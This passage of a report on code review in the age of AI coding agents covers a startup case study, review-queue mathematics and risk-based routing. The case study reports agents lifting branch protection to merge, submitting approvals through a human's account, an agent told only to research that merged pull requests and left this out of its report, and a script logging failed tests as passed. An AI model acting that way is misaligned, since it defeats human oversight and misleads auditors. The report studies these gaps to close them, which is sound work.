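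A named human owner gives the reviewer someone to question, but respondents wanted more than a name. They chose a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" about twice as often for AI-written changes (34%) as for human-written ones (16%), while interest in a named maintenance owner hardly differed (13% and 14%). The companion paper by Rahman and colleagues cites Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure of AI use. It also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that projects with such policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. However, projects that adopt a policy may already be more careful, and richer discussion doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers find more faults.

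Anyone can paste an ownership statement into a pull request, and an agent can do it automatically. A reviewer can make the statement more meaningful by asking the owner one question the diff doesn't answer, such as "How do you know nobody uses this column?"

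## Whether the record shows that a person approved

An agent that can paste an ownership statement into a pull request can often approve the pull request too. If it works through a developer's account, its approval looks like an ordinary one from that developer. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead.

When someone reviews a pull request, GitHub records the account, the time, the exact version of the code, and whether the review was an approval, a request for changes or a plain comment. The record doesn't show whether a person or an agent made the decision, or what they read before deciding.

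Separation of duties requires two people, but a platform can only check that there were two accounts. This rarely mattered when each account was used by one person. An older version of SLSA, a framework for securing how organisations produce software, defined strong authentication as a login that "maps back to a specific person", for example through a hardware security key. Such a key keeps strangers out of an account, but it doesn't stop an agent from using the account if the owner has given it access.

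Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, examined the documentation for four coding agents and for GitHub's controls. They found that GitHub's audit log for organisations records that an account submitted a review, but not whether the review was an approval, and keeps the entry for 180 days. The pull request does show whether the review was an approval, so an auditor can look there instead. But Farrag and Saber found no documented record that would show that someone had carried out the check.

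### Three people and many agents

Bashi AI makes software that reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for investment funds. When preparing for a SOC 2 audit, the company chose approval by someone other than the author as its evidence, although the audit criteria don't require a second reviewer.

The engineering team was Manji and two engineers, all of whom used agents. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. One session assigned work and merged changes, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code. No agent had its own account, and all of Manji's sessions used Manji's GitHub account, which could also change the branch protection settings.

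The study covers all 786 pull requests the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji links 657 of them to agents. Of these, 229 had explicit markers, and the other 428 came from Manji's account, which agents used to open nearly all of its pull requests. Saved session transcripts support that inference for 330 of the 342 cases recent enough to check. A bot that updates outside software packages opened another 63, which the figures below leave out.

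The company allowed a change into the main branch, or the branch that feeds the live product, only if another account had approved it and a required test had passed. Until 27 September, administrators could merge without the approval, and they usually did. From 28 September to 2 October, the team worked under the rule but switched it off for individual merges, mostly during emergency security work. From 3 October, the rule stayed on.

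| Period | Merges | Approved by another account on the merged revision | Test passed on the merged revision before the merge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October: main branch | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, from 3 October: other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

### How to check a merge

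Manji calculated these figures from GitHub's records of reviews and test runs, without assuming that branch protection had worked. For each pull request, Manji took the last revision before the merge and looked for an approval of that exact revision, submitted before the merge from an account other than the author's. An approval doesn't count if GitHub later dismissed it or the same reviewer replaced it with a new review.

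The next step is to find the required test's latest run on the same revision that started before the merge. That run must have passed and finished before the merge. If an earlier run were used instead, its pass could hide a later failure.

Both outcomes occurred on 14 October, in a stack of eight pull requests that agents had built. Each pull request in a stack builds on the branch of the one below it, and only the bottom one, here number 1337, goes into the main branch. An engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15. An agent session then merged the upper seven from the top down, each into the branch below.

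Number 1344, second from the top, fails. At 17:16:47 the session merged number 1345 into 1344's branch, which gave 1344 a new latest revision. Nine seconds later the session merged 1344. The engineer had approved the previous revision. The test on the new one eventually passed, but it didn't start until 17:27:29, ten minutes after the merge, so it can't have been a reason to allow the merge.

Pull request 1337 passes. The merges above had changed its latest revision too, but it was going into the protected main branch, so GitHub dismissed the old approval. The engineer approved the new revision at 17:51:59. The test started at 18:06:05 and passed 25 seconds later, and the merge came 14 seconds after that.

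Checking all 786 pull requests takes about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could run the check every night. Bashi AI had run it only once, for the study.

### The 71 merges

All 263 merges into the main branch after 3 October passed the check. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent session had submitted it. In 57 of those 71, the engineer's pull request also carried an agent marker. For these 57 merges, one agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub's record showed one colleague approving another's work.

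Manji made some of the decisions and had a session pass them on, and left others to sessions told to review the code critically. Nobody recorded which were which, so the company can no longer find out how many of the 71 changes were merged without a person deciding on them. The number could be anything from none to 71.

The approvals also added less evidence than they seemed to. Sessions issued 88 approval commands through Manji's account after 28 September, and 57 of them ran a script that approved only if every test on the latest revision had passed. A session had reviewed the code beforehand, but the script's condition largely repeated GitHub's existing test requirement.

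The other 192 merges were approved from the engineers' accounts, and Manji had no transcripts from their computers. One engineer reported using review agents that read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the findings and decided whether to post the review. In this case a person at least reported making the decision, but GitHub's record of it looks the same as for the 71.

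By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product, so an auditor sampling released changes could pick any of those 43. Manji expects the auditor would assume the technical lead had approved them, and proposes that companies disclose approvals submitted by agents. Companies would have to collect the evidence early, because Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days. A company that first investigated a merge after six months would probably find only the ordinary approval record.

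### How changes got past the rule

Manji's account could change the protection settings, so the agents that used it could too. On 25 September one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, and the two-step change was reversed only after that session and its helpers had merged nine pull requests. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, scripts lifted the rule for administrators before each merge and restored it afterwards, under a recorded emergency change. Anyone who inspected the settings between merges would have found the rule in force.

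In the transition period, 18 merges failed Manji's check. Fourteen got an approval afterwards and four never did. Approval after the fact can be legitimate in an emergency, if the company has a procedure for it. But a reviewer who sees a change only after release can't stop it, and may hesitate to object to something already live.

On 1 October the merge script also misread the test results. After a rerun of a failed job, it checked a combined status for the whole pull request instead of the required test on the latest revision, and treated everything as having passed. It merged four pull requests, which the company's change log listed as having passed. Three had failed the test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. Protection was off at the time, so the script was the only safeguard. It now reads the result of the required test.

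The seven stack merges on 14 October took 58 seconds, and six of them failed the check. They broke no company rule, because protection covered only the main and live branches, and the combined change went through the full procedure before it reached the main branch. But the engineer's last approval covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, which is hard to review at once. The engineer may reasonably have relied on the earlier reviews of the separate parts, but the record can't show how closely anyone looked at the combined change.

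Two more cases happened just after the study's cutoff. An engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that someone fix a faulty figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as full approvals, and both were merged through Manji's account without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request with the fix for one of them. Reviewers who want something fixed first should request changes and approve once they have seen the fix.

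The team often responded to agents' mistakes by writing more instructions. In August an agent told only to research and report back merged two pull requests and replaced a third with a new one. The agent's report didn't mention this, so Manji found out from a routine query. Between 21 September and 8 October the team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Software fully enforced three of them and partly enforced seven. The other 35 had the same weakness as telling an agent to "confirm before acting", because they existed only as text, which a later session would see only if it received the file.

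### Approvals of code that has since changed

On the protected branches, GitHub dismissed approvals as intended when the code changed after the reviewer approved it. From 28 September to 16 October, it dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests, and 83 of those 84 pull requests received a new approval before the merge. In 29 of the 106 cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with the main branch.

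One of the engineers described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort". If a quarter of pull requests come back for another approval, and many look unchanged, reviewers may get used to approving without reading, much as users do with chat prompts. A tool that shows only what has changed since the last approval would make it easier to notice the cases that need attention.

According to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), approvals usually remain valid when the point of comparison with the main branch moves without introducing new changes. If the repository requires a second contributor to review every push, though, reviewers must approve again. The same update stopped GitHub from adding together approvals from separate pull requests that contained the same commit and had the same destination. Before then, a team that required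 two approvals could have merged with only one on each of two pull requests.

### How far to trust the study

Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with help from Claude. The figures for the check are the strongest part, because they come from GitHub's records and anyone with access to the repository could recalculate them. The explanations are weaker, because GitHub's audit log wasn't available on the company's plan. The history of the protection settings comes instead from transcripts and from a change log that agents helped to write. That change log listed the four untested or failing merges as passed.

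The link between approvals and agents seems reliable. Manji matched commands in the transcripts to events on GitHub, then checked 15 approvals and 15 merges by hand. All the approvals were matched correctly. One merge was matched to the wrong command, but it still came from an agent.

What reviewers read is much less certain. Only two engineers answered the survey, and Manji is their manager. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests, one answered three out of five and the other four. Both thought their reviews had mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One of them ran a test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated checks. The finance report is a similar case, because nobody could have found it in the diff either.

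One startup can't show how common this is, and its strict period lasted only two weeks. But the case does show that a repository can meet a two-person rule on every merge even when nobody can tell whether two people were involved.

### Making approval something only a person can do

One remedy is to give each agent its own account, so that the record separates agents from people. Manji mentions another software project that did this in October 2026 after finding the same problem. Separate accounts aren't enough by themselves, because on GitHub the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. An agent's approval could still count towards the required number of approvals.

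Manji therefore suggests changing which approvals count. A repository can have a code-owners file, which lists who is responsible for each part of the code, and a rule that one of those owners must approve. If the file lists only people, agents can still comment and review, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule.

Checking approvals against a list of people works only if agents can't use those people's logins. An agent on a developer's computer may be able to approve a pull request with credentials stored there, so the person's approval has to come from somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a separate device. A note that reads "approved by Manji" is weak evidence if the agent could have written it.

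Agents also shouldn't have access to the protection settings. Bashi AI's agents needed to open, update and merge pull requests, which doesn't require the power to remove the approval rule. Without that power, they couldn't have made any of the switch-offs found in the transcripts, though Manji would have had to make the emergency changes personally. Another GitHub setting requires approval from someone other than the last person to push code. In the 71 merges, Manji's account had also made the final update to the branch, so this setting might have blocked some of them, but Manji hadn't tested whether the setting counts such updates.

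Three days after the study ended, the company had not put any of these remedies in place, so there are no results yet on how well they work or how much they slow the team down. It planned to give its agents their own identity before the audit.

SLSA's *Source*, the part of the framework that covers source code, sets a stricter standard. At its highest level, two "trusted persons", defined as humans, must agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must agree to the final revision, and code that moves to another branch generally needs a new review.

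So if an agent uploads a change under its own account, two people have to review it. The developer who gave the agent the task could be one of them, so the standard needn't require more people than ordinary code review. But that developer would have to review the code, which many developers today prompt for without reviewing.

SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates software packages, if no single person can influence its identity or code. A coding agent would be unlikely to qualify, because one developer's prompt can determine what it writes. SLSA also treats a control as continuous only while it stays on, so each time Bashi AI's scripts lifted the approval rule, the company would have had to restart its claim of continuity from a later revision.

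### GitHub's rules for its own agents

GitHub applies several of these ideas to its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. The agent's commits name it as the author and the person who requested the work as co-author, and they link to the session log. The agent can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge pull requests. The person who requested the work can approve the pull request, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else must approve it. This follows separation of duties by treating the person who requested the work as its author.

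The rule has an effect only in repositories that require approvals and only when GitHub identifies the work as an agent's. When another company's agent opens a pull request through a developer's account, GitHub treats it as the developer's own work. GitHub would have applied none of these restrictions at Bashi AI.

People can relax some of the other restrictions. By default, someone with write access must approve the cloud agent's code before automated workflows run on it, because workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. In March 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could turn this requirement off to get test results sooner (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*). Farrag and Saber also point to an "agent merge" feature in GitHub's Copilot app, which lets a user have a Copilot session fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it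 once the rules allow. They looked at 15 mechanisms that hold work back until a check takes place, across GitHub and the four agents. Thirteen were off by default, or users or administrators could switch them off or bypass them.

GitHub also lets approvals from Copilot's AI reviewer count toward the number a pull request requires, according to its *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), published on 1 September. These approvals are off by default, and administrators can limit them to certain files. GitHub dismisses them when new commits arrive, as it does with a person's approvals. Less than a week earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended the reviewer to pull requests written by bots, including its own cloud agent.

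The record is clearer for Copilot than for Bashi AI. Since 6 November, other software has been able to identify Copilot's reviews through explicit fields in GitHub's data, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). An auditor can therefore find Copilot's approvals and exclude them. But if a repository requires one approval and allows Copilot to give it, meeting the requirement no longer shows that a second person was even nominally involved.

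One Cursor product assesses the risk of each pull request and approves those below a level the customer has set. Farrag and Saber found that this kind of automation uses the authorisation of the user who set it up until someone makes it team-owned. They also found no documentation showing that GitHub would mark its approval as an agent's. The uncertainty at Bashi AI could therefore arise from a product's normal settings. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, so a customer could be answerable for a check that no person made.

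In Anthropic's Claude Code, auto mode by default blocks an agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved. This might not have helped with the 71 merges, because the session that submitted those approvals was acting on the engineers' pull requests, and GitHub then showed an approval from Manji.

Anthropic also offers Claude Approvals, a check that explicitly counts the people who approved a change. It came out in beta in late November as part of Claude Ship, a set of review agents. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, describes Claude Ship as an attempt to clear the queue of unreviewed code. A policy file sets how many people must approve a change and whether Claude may approve it too. The author can count as one of those people, so a policy that requires one person doesn't guarantee that anyone else reviewed the change.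 Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* warns of other ways to merge without human review. For example, Claude's approval can satisfy GitHub's own rule. Also, a policy that lets Claude approve doesn't by itself start a review, so Claude can approve code that no person or agent has reviewed.

A team can close those gaps by requiring approval from a person other than the author and making the check mandatory in GitHub. It would still need to keep agents out of people's accounts, because an approval that an agent submits as Manji would presumably count as a person's approval.

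## What happens to review when the number of changes grows

Suppose a team has ten reviewers who each take 40 minutes, on average, to review a change. Together they can review 120 changes in an eight-hour day. Even when fewer than 120 arrive, some may have to wait, because changes don't arrive evenly and some take longer to review than others. The less spare time the reviewers have, the longer they take to clear the backlog.

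The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treats the ten reviewers as one very fast reviewer and assumes that changes arrive at random. The average time from submission to decision, in working days, is then 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both measured in changes per day. With a capacity of 120, the average is 1/60 of a day, or 8 minutes, at 60 changes a day. It rises to 1/12 of a day, or 40 minutes, at 108 changes and a full day at 119. So adding 11 changes a day to a busy team can make the average change take 12 times as long. Above 120, the queue keeps growing and there is no stable average. If 150 changes arrive every day, the backlog grows by 30 a day. After 20 working days, a new change has about 600 others ahead of it, which is five days' work.

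The formula assumes that reviewers do nothing else, never tire and look at each change once. If the average change needs one and a half rounds of review, capacity falls from 120 changes a day to 80. The formula also treats the ten reviewers as one, but each review takes 40 minutes, so nobody would get an answer in 8 minutes. Finally, it assumes that anyone can review any change. The table shows what happens without those last two assumptions, first with ten reviewers who share a queue, and then with ten who each know a different part of the code and can review only that part.

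| Changes per day | One very fast reviewer | Ten reviewers, one shared queue | Ten reviewers, ten separate queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 minutes | 40 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 108 | 40 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 119 | 8 hours | 8 hours 25 minutes | 10 working days |

Most teams are probably somewhere between the last two columns. A team whose knowledge is divided among its reviewers can have long delays despite spare capacity overall, because one reviewer may have a full queue while another has nothing to do.

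### How fast the volume is growing

Anthropic (2026), in an account of how it rebuilt the system that stores its code, reports that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day by September. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each change, 30,000 changes a day would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight hours each. May's volume would have taken 52 people.

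The September figure looks more like a peak than an average. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes the company's chart, which shows around 1,000 merges per weekday in January, 3,000 in late May and 17,000 in early September, with a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Even at 17,000 a day, ten-minute reviews would occupy about 354 people.

Anthropic expects the growth to continue and calls the demand for merging code "practically infinite". It sells the model that writes the code, so it has an interest in presenting the growth as an achievement. It names source control, builds and automated checks as its bottlenecks, but not human review. That makes sense if most of the company works like the Claude Code team, which relies mainly on automated review. According to Willison, seven people built the new source control system, and the company moved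 to it within five months. A similar engineering project could not make human reviewers read ten times faster.

Volume has grown more slowly at Meta, but review is still falling behind. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffs per developer rose 51% in a year, while the diffs that people landed came to contain about twice as many significant lines. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours is falling, though the paper doesn't give the figures, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. The paper uses this backlog to argue for RADAR, a system Meta built to approve low-risk changes automatically.

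Increases in the number and size of changes compound. Suppose a team can review 120 changes a day but receives only 60, leaving half its time spare. With both of Meta's increases, it would receive about 91 changes a day, each about twice as long. At the same reading speed, it could review only about 58 of them a day, so its queue would keep growing.

Several other figures come from companies that sell to teams with this problem. Faros AI, which sells analytics about engineering teams, tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI, and Osmani quotes its March 2026 results. Houck (2026), *What are code reviews even for?*, includes figures published by DX, another analytics company. Kerner (2026), *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer,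 sponsored the survey.

Two academic studies are more independent. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares hundreds of firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools. Its data come from Jellyfish, another analytics vendor, which checked the manuscript only for confidential information. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the results for coding agents from the study's November version, which covers 655 firms. The second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), follows 802 developers at one software company whose chief technology officer had called for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. The company supplied data but took no part in the analysis.

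| Source | Number of changes | Size of each change | Effect on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues, at Meta | 51% more per developer | 106% more lines in diffs landed by people | Smaller share reviewed within 24 hours |
| Osmani, quoting Faros AI | Considerably more merged per developer | 51% larger | Median review time up 441.5% |
| Houck, quoting DX | More | Median 64% larger | No figure |
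| Kerner, on LeadDev's survey | Up at least 25% per developer, according to half of respondents | Larger, according to 67% | Slower according to 38%, faster according to 25% |
| Woodruff, on Chen and Stratton | 35.7% more | About 6% more lines, if both totals cover the same work | 56.1% longer from submission to approval |
| He and colleagues | Nearly doubled per developer | Larger | Twice as many pull requests per reviewer |

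The sources agree that there are more changes and that review is under strain, but not on how much. Faros found that the median review time rose by 441.5%, to more than five times what it was, while Chen and Stratton estimate that reviews take about one and a half times as long. Faros also found that the average review time only roughly doubled. A median can rise faster than an average if quick, routine reviews slow down more than already slow ones, so the 441.5% figure may describe routine reviews best.

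The comparisons differ too. Faros looked at teams that had come to use AI heavily, whereas Chen and Stratton estimated the effect of a firm adopting agents, which some of its developers may hardly use. Their estimate is probably the better guide for a typical firm, because their method also removes trends that affected all firms over the same years, but it may be too low for a team that uses agents all day.

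The same percentage rise can also be harmless for one team and unmanageable for another. An increase of 35.7% takes a team from 60 changes a day to 81, and in the simple formula the average time rises from 8 minutes to about 12. A team that starts at 90 changes a day would reach 122, which is more than its reviewers can clear. An average across hundreds of firms would combine both outcomes into one moderate figure.

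### Waiting, skimming, skipping and larger batches

A longer wait is the least dangerous result, since someone still reads the change. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review then took 58.5% longer. But a change can become unusable while it waits. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on overloaded software projects, points out that many pull requests are too out of date to merge by the time anyone reaches them, and that their authors may have lost interest. Osmani cites a paper in which the reviewer had abandoned 38% of the agent-written pull requests that projects rejected, so reviewers may not have judged those changes to be bad.

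Reviewers can also keep the queue moving by reading less of each change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and on 2,590 survey responses. Of the survey respondents, 35% said that at least half the time they did a less thorough review than they wanted to. 47% said this happened more often than before AI wrote code, and 19% said it happened less often. Many also felt pressure to review faster. One interviewee said of the people waiting for reviews, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

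About 9% of the people invited to take that survey responded, and those who struggle with reviews may have been more likely to respond. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools and so gives them little reason to exaggerate the trouble such tools cause.

Review records suggest the same, though less clearly. At the company He and colleagues studied, a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 repositories and found that 62% of approvals contained no words. In the same repositories, that share had risen by 8.5 percentage points since 2022, after staying flat from 2019 to 2022. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on the changes they approve, so it benefits if people believe reviewers don't read them.

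A reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so size and speed are better evidence of how closely changes are reviewed. Reviewsaur found that pull requests of over 1,000 lines got about a quarter as much attention per line as mid-sized ones. Among nearly 78,000 pull requests, it also counted 509 approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the diff, and these are only the clearest cases of rushed review.

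Chen and Stratton, by contrast, found that comments per change rose by 38.6% after firms adopted agents, and that time spent reviewing rose by 43.4% while coding time fell. Woodruff had written days earlier that most teams rubber-stamp the extra changes, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Review bots may have written some of the additional comments, although people still wrote most of the comments in that data. Management may also matter. He et al. studied a company with a public target for merged pull requests, where a reviewer who held up a colleague's change also lowered that colleague's count.

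Faros found that the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Osmani considers this the hardest of Faros's results to dismiss because no one had decided to stop reviewing. He doesn't give the starting level. If 10% of merges had skipped review before, for example, a 31.3% rise in that rate would bring it to only about 13%. In Reviewsaur's sample, a third of merges in repositories with several contributors had no approval.

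Other evidence on skipping review is mixed. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 19% of people said changes now merged without their review more often, and 14% said less often, a difference that could be chance. In the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues followed, unreviewed merges of agent-written changes had fallen sharply by early 2026. A project can prevent skipping by requiring an approval, but if its reviewers have no more time than before, they may just skim instead.

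Finally, authors can respond to review delays by putting five fixes into one pull request, so that they wait only once. DORA similarly argued that slow approvals lead to larger releases. Nearly every source reports larger changes, but that doesn't prove that authors are reacting to delays, because agents also tend to write more code for the same task. A company could test this by checking whether changes have grown most on the teams with the longest review queues.

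### Did more faults get through?

The evidence is mixed on whether more faults are reaching users, as would be expected if reviewers are reading less. A study by He and colleagues found that the rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat while the load on each reviewer doubled. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, according to Woodruff, who notes that their paper has no data on outages. Faros, however, reports that the ratio of incidents to pull requests more than tripled.

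Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes a third outcome. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, more than doubled its merges on peak weekdays, from about 30 to 74, and its incidents grew roughly in proportion. The risk of each change stayed about the same, so the company's change failure rate would have looked steady even though its customers would have had more than twice as many incidents. A company making more changes should therefore watch the number of incidents as well as the rate.

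The flat revert rate that He and colleagues found has several possible explanations. Automated reviewers, which within months of the target covered more pull requests than people did, may have caught problems that people no longer caught. Human review may never have prevented many reverts. Or the damage may take longer to appear, as with duplicated code or engineers who no longer know the system. The first explanation supports relying on AI reviewers and the last is a reason to worry about it, but a flat revert rate is consistent with both.

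Woodruff is more optimistic and sees the bottleneck as a working safeguard. After adopting agents, firms opened 35.7% more pull requests but resolved only 13.7% more of the tasks in their issue trackers, and Woodruff attributes the difference to reviewers sending bad work back. That probably explains some of it, but the same gap would appear if good work were waiting in a queue, or if agents opened several pull requests for one task. If Woodruff is right, reviewers should also be returning more changes, and the August version of the paper did find that a larger share of changes needed revision.

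### Limits on intake

*The Final Bottleneck* advises slowing the input to an overloaded review queue or dropping some of it, as engineers do with overloaded computer systems. Open-source projects have the most experience with overloaded queues, because anyone can send them a change and they can't make contributors help with reviewing. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had over 2,500 open pull requests when the essay appeared. Pi, another open-source project, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust, and sometimes stops accepting contributions for a while.

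*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes the growth in pull requests at Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled from June to October. One account opened 12 in under three hours, and some of the accounts had submitted over 500 across different projects.

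Lamb used to give every contributor a proper review, because the work of preparing a change showed commitment to the project. A short prompt to an agent can now produce the same pull request, so effort no longer filters out people with little interest in the result. The project's new rules try to restore some of that filter. Contributors without write access can have only three pull requests open for review at a time. The project also asks agents not to submit anything without meaningful human oversight, and its maintainers are much quicker to close a pull request when the author ignores their comments or pastes in an agent's reply.

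The limit of three makes contributors choose which of their changes matter most, which maintainers previously had to guess. But it applies to each account, so 100 active contributors can have 300 pull requests open at once, and 300 contributors can have 900. The number of newcomers to DataFusion was growing, so the rule could slow the growth in open pull requests but couldn't stop it. In December Lamb wrote that the number was still climbing and that this was unlikely to change.

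Automated tests were also delayed. On some days in the autumn, tests on DataFusion's pull requests took more than seven hours to start. The project moved contributors' tests to the contributors' own GitHub accounts, which use separate computing capacity, and the delay in its own repository fell to minutes. The project could not hand reviewing back to contributors in the same way, because few of them know the system well enough.

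Limits also turn away good work. A project that closes every pull request from strangers never finds out which of them would have become maintainers. Companies have less of this problem because they know who is submitting, and they could limit how many unreviewed changes each developer's agents may have open. If the limit is three, a developer with three open changes has to get one reviewed before submitting a fourth, and might review someone else's while waiting. The company would merge less than its agents could produce, which is hard to accept after paying for them, but the extra changes wouldn't have been reviewed properly anyway.

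A company can also set conditions for entering the review queue. Osmani suggests refusing to review a change unless it comes with a statement of its purpose, the test output and proof that someone ran it. Developers in the study by Newman and colleagues found that moving work back to authors and their tools was among the most helpful strategies, along with more organisational support for reviewing. Such conditions protect reviewers from obviously unfinished changes, although agents can fill in the required statements as easily as they fill in tickets.

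### Hiring, smaller changes and faster reading

Hiring more engineers eases a shortage of reviewers only if the new engineers review more changes than they and their agents submit. Suppose that each engineer's agents submit 13 changes a day and each engineer can review 12. A team of ten falls behind by ten changes a day, and a team of 20 falls behind by 20. Few programmers want a job in which they review more changes than they submit. Developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on reviews, or less than three hours of a 40-hour week, according to research that Houck cites.

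New reviewers also need to learn the system. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. This suggests that real teams are more like the table's ten separate queues than the shared one. A new reviewer can't shorten a specialist's queue until they have learned the specialist's part of the code, which takes longer if agents are rewriting it every week.

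Existing staff could review more. The median respondent in the survey by Newman and colleagues spent six to ten hours a week reviewing, so many could double their time. Firms in Chen and Stratton's data did shift work toward review, and reviewing time grew by a larger percentage than the number of pull requests, but delays still got longer. A plausible reason is that each change needed more attention.

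Smaller changes are easier to understand, but if an author splits a 600-line change into six, reviewers still have 600 lines to read, and they have to work out the context six times. Splitting is worthwhile if it leads to better reviews or fewer rounds of correction, but it can't make up for agents writing several times as much code.

Asking for less code works better. Lamb describes a DataFusion change that shrank during review from more than 1,200 lines of code and tests to the 191 that were merged. In another case, Lamb repeatedly asked the author to read the long agent-written comments and explain them in their own words, and the additions shrank from 1,526 lines to 1,164. Lamb chose these examples because they went well, and they took several rounds of expert review. A team would save more time by having its agents cut the code before anyone reviews it.

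AI may also help reviewers read faster. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% of respondents said AI had made their reviewing faster, and 11% said slower. But people who used AI for reviewing were slightly more likely to have trouble keeping up. People with too many reviews have more reason to try the tools, so this doesn't mean the tools fail. It does suggest that any time saved hasn't been enough to clear the queues.

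If reviewers doubled their speed, the example team could clear 240 changes a day instead of 120. Merges at Anthropic doubled roughly every five or six weeks between May and early September, and growth at that pace would use up the gain within two months. At a firm where the number of pull requests rises by a third and then levels off, doubling review speed would solve the problem.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates how easily AI effort can replace human effort in producing software. The estimated elasticity of substitution, which measures this, is 0.25. A value of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all, and any value below one means that each is of limited use without the other.

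A standard economic formula that uses this measure shows how strong the limit is. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 makes output equal to (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). With both at 1, output is 1. Doubling *A* alone raises output by 21%, and increasing *A* alone can never raise it by more than 26%. Doubling both doubles output. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the elasticity comes from tools that people used in a particular way. If AI took over reviewing as well as writing, human effort would matter less and the limit would rise.

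According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's model projects that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if reviewing improves at its present pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as quickly as coding. Woodruff worries that managers who see those numbers will demand quicker approvals, and that approval times won't show whether reviewers have become faster or stopped reading. A company that sets a target for approval time should therefore also test whether reviewers still catch faults, for example by adding known faults to some changes.

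*The End of Code Review* (2026) concludes that having AI write code while people review all of it is unsustainable, because the reviews delay delivery and provide only the appearance of assurance. For companies growing like Anthropic, that is hard to dispute. No realistic amount of hiring or faster reading would let people examine 17,000 changes a day with any care. The paper also says that agents should replace human reviewers, but this doesn't follow from the number of changes, since a company could instead merge fewer changes or have people review only some of them.

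## Sorting changes by risk so that people read fewer of them

Risk-based routing uses a change's estimated risk to decide how many people, if any, must approve it. Change boards already do a version of this with standard changes, but newer systems use software to sort every change as it arrives. The simplest systems sort changes by file path. GitHub, for example, lets administrators choose which paths its AI reviewer may approve. Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) is more elaborate.

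### How RADAR handles a diff

Adams and colleagues describe RADAR as a series of filters, and a diff that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer. RADAR first checks the source of the change, because Meta sets different conditions for different authors.

A codemod is a tool that applies one kind of edit across a codebase, such as replacing an outdated function everywhere it appears. If the codemod follows fixed rules, people approve it once, and its diffs then skip the risk score and the AI review. If a language model generates the edits, each diff can come out differently, so RADAR checks every one. Meta also has a coding agent, RACER, that does routine maintenance from "runbooks". Each runbook is a prepared prompt for one kind of job, such as removing code that nothing uses. At the time of the study, RACER landed about 3,000 diffs a week.

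| | Fixed-rule codemod | AI codemod | RACER runbook | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
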